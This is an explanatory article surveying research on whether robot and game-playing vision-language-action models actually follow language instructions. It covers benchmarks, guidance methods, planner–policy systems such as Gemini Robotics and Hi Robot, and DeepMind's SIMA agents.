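| Mention of another object | "Regardless of the drawers being open or closed" comes first | 42.4 | 68.6 |
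| Descriptions instead of names | The bottle becomes a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks" | 7.4 | 30.4 |

A policy that ignored words would have scored about 10 per cent in every row, so both models were using the commands. But they seem to have relied on a few familiar words. Changing the word order hardly affected the results, while adding an irrelevant remark about a steady hold lowered π0's score by 40 points. When descriptions replaced the names, π0 did no better than a policy with no command. The pretrained backbone may well associate grapes with wine, but the policy didn't use that association to control the arm.

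Other groups found larger and smaller effects. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites LIBERO-Para, a benchmark on which paraphrasing substantially lowered success on Goal tasks. Xie and Alanwar cite losses of 22 to 52 points for five models, although their own paraphrases barely lowered the scores of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The effect presumably depends on how much a paraphrase differs from the training sentences. Zhan and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases written by another AI model. This raised π0's average over the five rewordings (excluding the random order) from 45 to 67 per cent but left π0.5's at about 76, so a lack of variety in the training sentences explains part of π0's difficulty but little of π0.5's.

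A policy that understood the words should also be able to follow new combinations of them. Zhan and colleagues left two Goal tasks out of the training data, though the objects in them still appeared in other tasks. They then trained π0.5 briefly on the two missing tasks. It succeeded in 31 per cent of trials after 100 training steps, mostly on one of the two tasks, and in 91 per cent after 1,000 steps. It learned the new tasks quickly, but knowing the objects was not enough for it to do them reliably.

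Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the effect of commands inside the network. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, using activation patching:

1. The model predicts a movement from a recorded image and its correct command, and a program saves the network's internal activations.
2. The model makes a second prediction from the same image with an altered command.
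3. The program repeats the second prediction but copies in the saved activations at one layer. If the error changes a lot, that layer carried information from the command that affected the movement.

One test altered the commands at 10,000 moments in recordings of long LIBERO tasks. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had an especially strong effect, and removing the command also had an effect. Replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 the effect was about the same as that of substituting a synonym.

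The π0.5 results need some caution because most of the measurements used a faster approximation of activation patching. The approximation agreed closely with true activation patching for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). The measurements also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a large effect shows that the command influenced the movement but doesn't show that the movement was correct. If the command is "right" and the arm moves differently but not to the right, the test still records an influence.

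### Amplifying the effect of the command

If a command has some influence on the movement, an engineer can try to enlarge it. Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance, which adapts classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The system predicts a movement with the command, a_cond, and another from the picture alone, a_uncond. It then combines them:

a = a_uncond + ω × (a_cond − a_uncond)

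Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. A larger ω makes the robot move further in the direction in which the command changed its prediction.

For example, suppose the familiar soup is to the right of the gripper and the requested tomato sauce is to the left. From the picture alone, the policy would move 4 cm to the right. With the command, it would move only 2 cm to the right, so the command shifts the movement 2 cm to the left, but the gripper still moves towards the soup. With ω = 1.5, the robot moves 4 + 1.5 × (−2) = 1 cm to the right. With ω = 3, it moves 4 + 3 × (−2) = −2 cm, which is 2 cm to the left, towards the sauce. The formula doesn't guarantee that the larger shift will produce a good movement, and Fang and colleagues found that a large ω made the arm less accurate. They chose 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

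They obtained the picture-only prediction in two ways. The simpler way is to run the same model without a command, which needs no training. The other is to train a second model to act from images alone. The table shows π0.5's averages on LIBERO-CF in per cent.

| Version | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Completes usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
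| Guidance with the same model | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Guidance with a second model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

With the better version, the robot did the wrong task 24.7 points less often and the right one 8.5 points more often. In many trials, then, it no longer did the old task but didn't complete the new one either. This might still be an improvement in a home, where a robot that achieves nothing is often better than one that throws away the wrong object.

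Guidance does little for a policy that hardly responds to words, because the difference it multiplies is close to zero. Even with ω = 3, OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 0.4 to 2.1 per cent. Guidance also can't give a policy a skill it lacks. The overhead is modest, with each prediction taking about 130 milliseconds instead of 80 and the second model roughly doubling memory use.

As an alternative, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with some of its commands blanked out, so that one model would learn to act both with and without words. This made the model rely on the picture even more. In the Spatial-based tasks, even with guidance, it touched the requested object in 9.5 per cent of trials, down from 39.3 per cent, and did the usual task in 86.5 per cent.

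### Are small simulated data sets to blame?

LIBERO might exaggerate the problem. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on a few dozen tasks before they test it, which could temporarily suppress abilities the model gained from far larger data. The scores are for the fine-tuned models, so they don't show how the original models would behave.

Fang and colleagues answered part of this objection with tests on a real arm. They fine-tuned a version of π0.5, already trained on DROID's real-robot recordings, on several tabletop scenes. Each scene had one main task with 20 demonstrations and two other tasks with one demonstration each, or none if the object was new. They ran ten trials per command. In one scene, the main task was to pick up the middle cup from a row of three identical cups. When told to pick up the left or right cup, the robot went to the correct one in only 20 and 30 per cent of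 trials, respectively.

The failure is therefore not limited to simulation. But the researchers deliberately made one task twenty times as common as the others, so these results can't show how often the problem occurs with balanced data. They also found signs of the broader ability that the objection depends on. The robot picked up a cube in five of ten trials and a toy basketball in six, although it had seen neither in fine-tuning. In four of the five failures with the cube, it went for the familiar object.

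Guidance with a second model helped here too, raising the rate of touching the right object by an average of 9.4 points and success by 17.2. A few extra demonstrations helped even more. The researchers trained versions with zero, one or two demonstrations of four less common tasks, and the totals over 40 trials were as follows:

| Demonstrations of each less common task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
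|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Two demonstrations per task helped about as much as guidance with one demonstration. This is expected from the mutual-information argument, since even a few recordings of the same scene with a different command make the words informative. Thousands more recordings with only one command per scene would leave the mutual information at zero.

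Evidence from models trained on large, varied real-world data is scarcer and mixed. The original π0 had such data but followed commands poorly, while π0.5 did far better and RT-2 could usually tell symbols apart. LIBERO probably overstates how often a well-trained robot fails to follow instructions, but the cause it reveals is real and would affect anyone who fine-tunes a robot on a few household routines.

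### Instructions about how to act

All of these tests concern which task to do. People also tell each other how to do a task, as in "keep it upright" or "pick it up by the handle". In October 2026, Park and colleagues tested five models on such instructions, including two whose designers had tried to improve instruction-following. They used SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates a real robot arm's tasks.

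First they collected 684 failed attempts. Another AI model watched each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences, and a check of 50 corrections found that 44 described the failure accurately. The robot then tried again from the same starting point in three ways: with no correction but new random noise in its movements, with the correction, and with a reversed correction that gave the opposite advice. Added up over the five models, the results were:

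| Second attempt | Successes out of 684 |
|---|---|
| No correction, new random noise | 143 |
| Correction | 70 |
| Reversed correction | 56 |

Trying again without advice worked twice as often as trying again with correct advice. That comparison is slightly biased against the advice, because the corrected attempts reused the random noise that had led to the failure. Comparing correct advice with reversed advice avoids this problem, and the difference there was small and not statistically significant for any of the five models. Four models did better with the correct advice and one did better with the reversed advice, so a slight benefit is still possible.

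Park and colleagues also had a vision-language model monitor the robot and send it instructions during the task. When the monitor sent instructions only after detecting a failure, average success barely changed. When it sent one at every check, success fell by 12.9 points for the three general models and by 17.0 for the two designed to follow instructions. The extra sentences seem to have disrupted these policies much as the remark about a steady hold disrupted π0.

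The researchers suspect that the cause is the way robot data pair words with movements. A recording usually has one command, such as "put the carrot on the plate", for the whole sequence of reaching, grasping, lifting and lowering. The command identifies the task but doesn't indicate when the hand should move left or down. To test this, the team kept the recordings and added descriptions of the movement in each part. Models trained on these descriptions moved in the direction that a correction specified in about 84 per cent of episodes. Models given the same amount of training with the original commands did so in 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

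This is good evidence that more detailed labels can help a model connect words about how to do a task with the arm's movements. But the labels did not consistently raise task success, perhaps because a robot can complete most standard tasks without such detail. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, in which the robot can succeed only by following the details of the instruction. It may have to take a given path around a transparent barrier, hold an object by a particular part or put it down in a particular place. None of the models followed these details reliably, including those trained on the more detailed descriptions.

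## Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Hi Robot: a reasoning model directs an acting model

If a policy responds to only a few familiar words, another model can phrase commands in those words. In 2025, Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence each built a system in which a VLM plans the task and sends short commands to a VLA, which moves the robot. SayCan divided the work similarly, but its language model received no images and could only rate labels from a fixed list. The newer planners receive camera images and write their commands as ordinary sentences.

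### Packing a suitcase for London

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes two models based on Google's Gemini. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (for "embodied reasoning"), interacts with the user, breaks the task into steps and decides when each step is finished. The policy, also called Gemini Robotics 1.5, is a VLA that can control two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid. The planner calls the policy as a tool that takes a line of text, just as it calls a web search.

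Google's team explains the system with the command "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London":

1. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast and works out which clothes to take.
2. It writes a plan and sends the policy instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
3. The policy breaks the instruction into pieces that last a few seconds each, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe".
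4. It may break these down further, into "move the gripper to the left" or "close the gripper".
5. It outputs the numbers that move the arms.

The policy doesn't receive the forecast and doesn't need it, because the planner has already used it to choose the rain jacket. The missing context would matter if it affected how to pack. For example, if the itinerary showed that the user would walk from the station in the rain, a thoughtful person would put the jacket on top, but "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" doesn't specify where in the luggage it should go.

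Steps 3 and 4 are optional. When the engineers switch them on, the policy writes its reasoning as text and adds it to its context before it moves the robot. The policy then has both the planner's instruction and its own reasoning, whereas the part of π0.5 that moves the robot receives only the subtask.

In one published example, the humanoid packed objects into a white bag, writing out its next step as it worked. After it grasped a tennis ball, it changed the step from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag, without a separate detector to confirm the grasp. Later, a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left, and it then wrote that it should pick up the bottle with its left hand. SayCan would have recorded the first grasp of the bottle as done and moved on to the next step.

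Written reasoning also improved the policy's average progress on longer tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour. According to the team, the reasoning helps by splitting a hard translation into two easier ones. The pretrained backbone is good at turning "sort the clothes" into small steps, and a phrase such as "move the gripper to the left" is much easier to turn into movement. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that policies learn to follow words about direction when their training data describe each part of a movement.

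### Which model failed

To find out how much the planner mattered, the team gave robots eight long tasks. Some needed a web search, such as sorting rubbish by the local rules or choosing food for someone with a nut allergy. Others required the robot to remember how a desk had looked and restore it, or to put blocks in a drawer in nine steps. The same VLA was tested by itself with written reasoning, directed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (a general-purpose model), and directed by ER 1.5.

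By itself, the VLA never averaged more than 44 per cent progress on a task. Under ER 1.5 it often came close to 80 per cent, nearly double what it achieved under Gemini 2.5 Flash on the more complex tasks. The VLA presumably couldn't search the web when it worked alone, so part of its low score reflects a missing tool. The comparison between the two planners is fairer, and the team also published a breakdown of the failures, in per cent:

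| What went wrong | Gemini 2.5 Flash plans | ER 1.5 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, or wrong instruction to the VLA | 25.5 | 9 |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6 | 4 |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 22 |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 points of improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash surely has enough general knowledge to pack a suitcase, so its errors resemble those of GPT-4, which planned for π0.5 without experience with the robot.

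VLA failures also fell, from 13 to 9 per cent, although the VLA was the same. This may be chance, but a correct instruction can also be hard for the VLA to follow, and the resulting failure would be counted as the VLA's. The row also combines cases where the arm reached for the wrong object with cases where it dropped the right one, so it doesn't separate interpretation failures from execution failures.

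The scoring can also hide misread instructions. In a separate test of the VLA, one command was to place a bottle in the leftmost compartment of a rack, but a robot that chose any other compartment still earned 0.75 points out of 1. Another was to insert a plum blossom into a glass vase "vertically and carefully". The robot earned full marks for inserting it, and the scoring rules have no criterion for care.

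### A person in place of the policy

Google has since updated the planner twice. Google (2026) introduced ER 1.6 in April, and ER 2 followed in July. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a useful comparison in which the planner directs either a VLA or a person who operates the robot remotely. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's commentary, gives the scores from Google's chart, in per cent:

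| Who or what carries out the commands | ER 1.6 plans | ER 2 plans |
|---|---|---|
| A person operating the robot | 63.6 | 74.0 |
| A VLA on a real robot | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| A VLA in simulation | 37.4 | 42.9 |

If the tasks were the same in the first two rows, replacing the VLA with a person adds 14 points under ER 2, while replacing ER 1.6 with ER 2 adds about 11 points with the real VLA. Both halves of the system therefore have room to improve. eesel AI suggests that the person recovers from bad grasps and fills in intentions that the instruction left out. That is plausible, but the 14-point gain would then combine better execution with better interpretation, and we can't tell how much each contributes. The 26 points still missing when a person is in control must come from the planner, the person or the limits of the machine.

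ER 2 is also better than its predecessors at following a task's progress on video. It sorts frames into five bands, from just begun to nearly finished, with 57.4 per cent accuracy, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. When asked to identify the moment something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is 91.3 per cent accurate and off by 0.96 seconds on average. A one-second delay could cause a robot to overfill a cup, though it would be harmless in a task like putting away socks.

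Google released a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, on the same day. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that is told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it there. She also announces a test of whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls from the VLA. Delicate movements remain difficult, and better planning cannot make up for that. According to press reports collected in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the system unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but tied a rubbish bag in only 44 per cent and sealed a ziplock bag in 40 per cent.

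### Hi Robot: learning from imagined requests

Physical Intelligence's *Hi Robot* handles requests that change or restrict a familiar task, such as "bus all the yellowish things" from a table or "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich? I'm allergic to pickles". Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) built it from two copies of the same 3-billion-parameter VLM, training one as the planner and turning the other into a π0 policy. The planner writes a new command every second, or as soon as the user speaks.

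Recordings of robots rarely include people making such requests, so the team produced the requests artificially:

1. People steered robots through whole tasks, and the team cut the recordings into pieces of one to three seconds with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce".
2. A large VLM received the pictures and the label for a piece and made up something a user might have said just before it, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" It also wrote a spoken reply for the robot.
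3. The planner learned the reverse, to produce the label from the pictures and the user's remark.

For the label "pick up KitKat", the imagined remark might be "Can you get me something sweet?" Through such training examples, the planner picks up some of the large model's general knowledge, in this case that a KitKat is sweet. The planner learns to output labels from the robot's own recordings, and the policy learns from the same labels, so the two models share a vocabulary, which helps with the hand-off between them.

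The team tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command from the planner suited the user's request and the scene. Hi Robot's commands were on average more than 40 per cent more accurate than those of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that directed the same policy. The team prompted GPT-4o to choose from a list of the policy's most common labels, but it still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle", identified almost everything as a plate or a spoon, and issued commands to pick up new objects while the robot's gripper was full.

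Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o often lost track once the robot began to move, so its difficulty was probably not with the request itself. Hi Robot's planner, by contrast, had trained on recordings with pictures from every stage of the work, including perhaps thousands of moments in the middle of a task.

When trained without the imagined requests, the planner named objects in the scene correctly but ignored the user's restrictions, for example by putting pickles in the sandwich. A single policy trained on the same requests, with no separate planner, often went back to clearing the whole table after a user had asked it to clear only part.

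In another comparison, an expert typed the commands in place of the planner, and the policy carried them out almost perfectly. This is surprising because Driess and colleagues found that π0 followed commands poorly when clearing tables. The labels may explain the difference, since each one covers a two-second piece and specifies which object comes next. The expert also chose commands that seemed likely to succeed, so the result doesn't show that the policy would have followed any reasonable command.

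### "That's not trash"

In one trial, the robot had picked up a bowl to put it away when the user said "that's not trash", and it put the bowl back down. The remark made the planner run again at once, using the user's words and a picture of the bowl in the gripper. The planner needed the picture to identify what "that" referred to before it sent the policy a new command. The user can then signal that the robot may return to its original task.

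The policy never received the remark, only the planner's command. The same is true in π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released two months later. This works well for a ban on pickles, because the planner can respect it by never sending "pick up the pickles", but less well for a request about how to move. If the user says "careful, that bowl is full", the planner has to include that caution in its command, and the policy must have learned how to move in response.

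### Losses between the two models

A planner may choose the right step but phrase it in a way that the policy can't use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating this problem in *Spotter*. They stopped two policies, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, whenever a grasp failed in a kitchen simulator. A VLM received the camera images and wrote what had gone wrong and what to do differently, and its answer became the policy's next instruction. With up to three rounds of advice, the policies corrected fewer than one in ten of the failed grasps, only slightly more than when they tried again with new random seeds. Cosmos Policy supports only the official instructions from its training, so even perfect advice would have been an unsupported instruction. Some of the advice may also have been wrong, so phrasing isn't the only possible cause.

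Either model can also attach a phrase to the wrong object. Google's team found the planner doing this when they had another model invent trick requests. In one, ER 1.5 was asked to point to the green bag of sea salt and vinegar crisps. The only green bag in the scene was jalapeño flavour, and ER 1.5 pointed to it anyway. In a kitchen, the VLA would then be instructed to fetch something the user hadn't asked for. The VLA can also make this kind of mistake when the instruction is correct, as when the LIBERO policies fetched the soup instead of the sauce.

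A third kind of loss occurs when a step fails and the system doesn't detect it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a policy has to move a lime from a pan to a plate. The gripper closes without grasping the lime at step 160, but by step 192 the arm is moving towards the plate as if it held the lime. This policy had no planner, but adding one doesn't guarantee that the robot will retry a failed step. In Google's long tasks, 4 per cent of attempts with ER 1.5 as the planner failed because the system ended a step too early or too late. Shi and colleagues say that Hi Robot's planner needs better information about how well the policy completes each command.

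Images of the present moment may not be enough for this. Li and colleagues saved the simulator's state just after a failed grasp and had Cosmos Policy try again from there with different random seeds. They then asked VLMs to tell the successful attempts from the failed ones using only images from around the saved moment, which didn't show what the robot had already tried. GPT-6 Astra ranked the successful attempt higher in 53 per cent of pairs and a Qwen model in 51 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

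### Referential guidance: moving the hand to the right object

Two papers from September 2026 try to repair these losses without retraining the policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, start from the observation that a policy that goes to the wrong object often still knows how to handle the right one. They treat the chance of completing a stage of a task as the chance of reaching the right object times the chance of succeeding from there, and try to raise the first factor. Their method, Referential Guidance or ReGuide, works as follows:

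1. A separate program finds the object and the destination that the instruction names.
2. ReGuide adds up the movements that the policy is about to make and predicts where the gripper will end up.
3. If the gripper is heading for a different object, or isn't getting anywhere, ReGuide takes over and moves it to a position near the right one. It takes the position and the angle of the hand from the policy's training demonstrations.
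4. The policy receives a new picture and takes over again, within limits on its movements that also come from the demonstrations.

Suppose the familiar soup is 10 cm to the right of the gripper and the requested sauce is 10 cm to the left. If the policy's next five actions each move the gripper 2 cm to the right, the predicted endpoint is at the soup, so ReGuide can intervene before the gripper gets there. Counterfactual Action Guidance can only enlarge whatever effect the command already has on the policy.

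The team tested ReGuide on 16 LIBERO tasks, each of which changed either the object, the destination or the surrounding scene of a training task. The table gives success rates in per cent, without ReGuide and then with it.

| Policy | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 / 96.8 | 14.0 / 70.8 |
| π0.5 | 94.0 / 94.2 | 39.0 / 94.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 / 94.2 | 13.0 / 69.1 |

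Counterfactual Action Guidance raised π0.5's score on the changed tasks to only 41.4 per cent and lowered its score on the original ones to 81.4 per cent. ReGuide had an advantage in this comparison because the simulator gave it the objects' exact positions. When ReGuide had to find the objects with cameras, π0.5 still succeeded in 87.5 per cent of the changed tasks, more than twice its score without help. On a real arm, ReGuide raised success on new combinations and unfamiliar objects from 15 in 100 trials to 90 in 100.

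These results are strong evidence that many failures come from choosing the wrong target. In one experiment, the researchers moved the gripper next to the right object and then returned control to π0.5. On eight of the changed tasks, its rate of successful grasps rose from 64.5 to 95.8 per cent. If 95.8 per cent is a fair estimate of how often π0.5 succeeds once the gripper is in position, it had been reaching a workable position at the right object in about 67 per cent of trials (64.5 / 95.8). The grasps also depended on the policy's own skill. When the researchers replaced its actions after the handover with a scripted movement that lowered and closed the gripper, success on the changed tasks fell from 94.5 to 38.1 per cent.

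However, ReGuide doesn't improve the policy's understanding of language. The program that finds the object interprets the description instead, so a misleading description could lead it to the wrong object. The method also assumes that an instruction consists of an object and a destination, so it can bring the sponge to the right table but can't represent "gently". Guidance also helps little when the policy lacks the skill. With a moka pot, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each succeeded in only 2 of 50 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 49.

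### Spotter: the policy leads

Spotter reverses the usual order of command. The policy receives the user's instruction and starts to move, while a VLM checks its work in parallel:

1. A small, fast model examines each chunk of movement and flags anything suspicious. Its threshold is low, because a missed error costs more than a false alarm.
2. After two flags in a row, or at once if the gripper seems to be empty, a larger model examines the images, the robot's sensor readings and the history of the episode.
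3. If the larger model confirms an error, the robot stops. The model writes a short plan from basic movements, such as "lift", "rotate wrist" and "retreat", and states what it expects to observe afterwards.
4. A program carries out the plan, and the policy resumes.
5. The larger model checks its expectation against what happened next. If the repair failed, it tries a different kind.

The policy can't run far ahead of these checks. If it has started chunk i and the latest checked chunk is j, Spotter requires i − j ≤ K, where K is a fixed limit, and otherwise makes the policy wait.

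On the lime attempt, the larger model detected that the gripper was empty only after the arm had left the pan. It returned the arm to its earlier position and moved the gripper to the right, because the first attempt had missed to the left. It made this correction with basic movements, so it didn't have to describe it to the policy in words, an approach that had failed when the researchers tried it.

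With GPT as the larger model, Spotter raised π0.5's success rate by 7.5 points in the kitchen simulator. The rate rose from 47.2 to 57.0 per cent on a hard set of two-armed tasks, and from 53 to 83 per cent on a real robot. With Qwen, a successful episode took 13 to 16 seconds longer than with the policy alone, but about 70 per cent less time than when Qwen planned every step. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over planners that make the robot wait, though ER 2 can also plan its next step while the robot moves.

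Spotter can in principle correct an arm that reaches for the wrong object as well as one that misses the right one, but an overall success rate doesn't show how much of the gain came from each kind of correction. Its main limitation is that the user's words go straight to the policy at the start of a task, and the policy can't look up the weather in London or work out that someone with an allergy needs a different sandwich. Such requests still need a planner to turn them into steps the policy can follow.

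## SIMA and SIMA 2: following instructions in video games

Video games give researchers an inexpensive way to test how much of the planning and acting a single network can do, because games simulate whole worlds and mistakes don't damage equipment. Google DeepMind has built two agents that follow instructions in video games. SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, 2024) follows short commands and leaves the planning to the user. SIMA 2 (2025) is built on a Gemini model and can work out many of the steps itself.

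In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, calls playing in real time from the screen image alone "hard mode". He adds that the real world is both harder and easier than video games, so a good score in a game may not predict how well a robot would do.

### Pictures in, keystrokes out

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, an agent that plays video games through the same interface as a human player. It receives images of the screen and a line of text such as "go to the spaceship", and it outputs keystrokes and mouse movements in sequences of eight actions. It has no access to the game's internal records, and the commercial games don't pause while the network computes. Because the interface is the same everywhere, the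 team could use more than ten environments, including No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets, the Viking survival game Valheim, and simpler worlds built for research.

The agent learned by behaviour cloning from recordings of people playing. In some recordings, one person watched the screen and gave instructions to another, who held the controls. In others, a person played freely, then watched the recording and wrote instructions for it. The first method ties words to actions more closely because the instruction causes the action. With the second, a player who picked up a branch on the way to a lake might later label that moment "collect wood", which describes the action but not the player's reason for it.

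Most of the training tasks take less than about ten seconds. For longer tasks, the user or another model has to supply a series of short commands.

### Pretrained for pictures but not for words

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the part of SIMA that encoded instructions started from random weights rather than from a pretrained language model. SIMA's two pretrained networks were both for vision: SPARC had learned to match details of images with text, and Phenaki had learned to predict video. SIMA could therefore learn words only from the annotated gameplay. If the players always wrote "wood", the agent had no way to know what "lumber" meant.

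SIMA's pretrained vision improved its performance when Abi Raad and colleagues compared the full agent with a version whose image network was trained from scratch. The full agent did significantly better overall, though when they tested the seven environments separately, the difference was significant in only four. This is evidence that web data can help an agent see. The experiment didn't test whether web data can help an agent interpret a command, so SIMA is a useful comparison for SIMA 2 on that question.

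### Guidance with two actions

When SIMA plays, it uses classifier-free guidance, the technique that Fang and colleagues later adapted for robot arms. Instead of combining two predicted movements, a program combines two scores for each possible action, one with the instruction and one from the picture alone:

s = s(image, text) + λ × [s(image, text) − s(image)]

Here λ = ω − 1, where ω is Fang and colleagues' parameter, so λ = 0 gives the ordinary policy. The scores are logits, so the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its score.

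Suppose that the character is standing next to a tree with an axe, and the user types "go to the spaceship", which is to the left. With invented scores and only two possible actions, the result would be:

| Version | Score for swinging the axe | Score for turning left | Chance of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 2.0 | 0.0 | 12% |
| Picture and instruction (λ = 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
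| Guidance with λ = 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Guidance with λ = 2 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 92% |

The instruction makes turning left more likely even without guidance, but the agent would still usually chop the tree. With guidance, turning left becomes more likely than chopping once λ exceeds one third.

The chosen keystroke is always a valid action, unlike an enlarged arm movement, but a large λ can still favour a poor choice. If a third action scored −3 from the picture alone and 0 with the instruction added, it would reach 6 at λ = 2 and beat the other two, only because the instruction had raised its score the most.

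Abi Raad and colleagues measured the effect of guidance in three research environments. Without it, the agent did noticeably worse, but still significantly better than an agent that had never received instructions. The trained policy was therefore already using the instructions, which may be why guidance worked.

### Tests that can't be passed without the words

If a scene contains a carrot, a knife and a chopping board, an agent can guess without an instruction that it should cut the carrot. Abi Raad and colleagues use this example to explain why a test needs to allow many different actions and ideally pair each starting state with several commands. LIBERO-Object doesn't meet this standard.

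Many of the team's tasks in the research environments also include distractors, which are objects that the instruction doesn't mention. If the agent interacts with one, the attempt fails immediately. Without this rule, an agent that ignored the colour in "lift the green cube" and lifted four cubes in random order would score 100 per cent, given enough time, because it would always reach the green one eventually. With the rule, it would score 25 per cent. In other tests, the team swaps the instruction in the middle of a task to see whether the agent switches to the new one.

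Commercial games don't record whether a player has followed an arbitrary instruction. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, which display a lot of text, a program can look for an on-screen message that signals success. For other tasks, people who have played the game for at least 16 hours watch a video of the attempt, usually five per video. They mark the attempt as a failure if the agent does something irrelevant before carrying out the instruction.

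These tests are slow, and the researchers would have preferred a faster measure, such as how accurately the agent predicts the keystrokes in recordings it hasn't trained on. But beyond the most basic skills, prediction accuracy was at best weakly correlated with how well the agent played.

### SIMA without language

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained and tested an agent without any instructions. This is a cleaner control than removing the command from a policy trained with commands, such as π0, which may perform worse simply because an input it was trained with is missing.

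On a set of tasks from No Man's Sky, the success rates were:

| Player | Success rate |
|---|---|
| People experienced in the game | 60% |
| SIMA | 34% |
| Agent without language | 11% |

Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) describes the agent without language as behaving in an "appropriate but aimless manner". For example, it might gather resources, as players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere. Such habits probably account for its 11 per cent success rate. SIMA scored 23 points higher, which closed slightly less than half of the 49-point gap between the agent without language and experienced players.

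Google DeepMind compared several agents with specialists that had each trained on a single environment, setting the specialists' average score at 100. SIMA scored about 165, and the control agent without language scored just above 30. Agents tested on an environment they had never trained on scored about 90. These agents tended to be good at common skills, such as walking down a hill, while the specialists were better at skills specific to the game.

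The marking was strict, which may explain why experienced players scored only 60 per cent. Some people opened the starship menu before they recharged the mining beam, and the judges could fail them for this even if they completed the task. The judges didn't know that they were watching people. They also disagreed about some of the more ambiguous tasks, so a perfect score may be impossible.

SIMA presumably lost some points in the same way. The overall rate doesn't separate these lapses from misread commands or clumsy play. But SIMA did worse at skills that need precision, such as combat, building and using tools, so at least some of its failures probably came from clumsy play.

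### SIMA 2: a Gemini model at the keyboard

SIMA 2 replaces this collection of networks with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model. Like RT-2, it is a vision-language-action model, but it outputs actions as structured text, which a program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys. The same text can also contain private reasoning and replies to the user, and the model selects which to produce at each step.

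SIMA 2's training starts with recordings of human play, mixed with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on. The SIMA Team calls this co-training crucial for keeping the model's abilities in conversation, vision and reasoning.

The recordings contain people's keystrokes but not their thoughts, so the team added what it calls bridge data. It selected a relatively small number of good recordings and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, add reasoning and dialogue consistent with what the player could see at the time. If a player looking for iron turned towards a cave, for example, the added text might say that iron is probably underground. SIMA 2 then learned to produce both the text and the keystrokes. The bridge data also include moments after a task is complete, when no one presses anything, so that the agent learns to stop. Hi Robot also used a large model to generate training data,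 but mainly to invent what the user might have said.

Gemini Pro had access to a player's actions but not the reasons for them, so the reasons it wrote were guesses. Training on these guesses teaches SIMA 2 to produce plausible reasons alongside suitable actions, but doesn't guarantee that the reasons will determine the actions. It was likewise uncertain whether RT-2's written plans determined its actions.

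The last stage is reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a saved game, an instruction and a verification function, a small program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. The team obtained tasks in two ways:

- People started from random points in a game, explored the surroundings and suggested things to do.
- A program ran the verification functions over recordings of human play, found moments when someone had achieved a goal, and paired each one with a nearby saved game.

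The team removed tasks that a person couldn't finish within the time limit. SIMA 2 earned a reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about its surroundings, with extra rewards on some tasks meant to improve how well it followed instructions. This training should strengthen the effect of language on the agent's behavior if similar surroundings come with different instructions.

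### The house like a ripe tomato

In one demonstration, a user tells SIMA 2 to "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato". The model writes in its reasoning that the target must be the red house down the street, then goes there. In another, the command is an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, and the agent chops down a tree. SIMA 2 also follows commands in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although all the instructions in its gameplay data were in English.

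In Zhan and colleagues' tests, π0 failed to follow instructions that used indirect descriptions. SIMA 2's written reasoning may help with such descriptions by turning them into plain phrases, such as "red house", before the agent acts. Unlike π0.5, SIMA 2 still has the user's original words when it chooses its actions.

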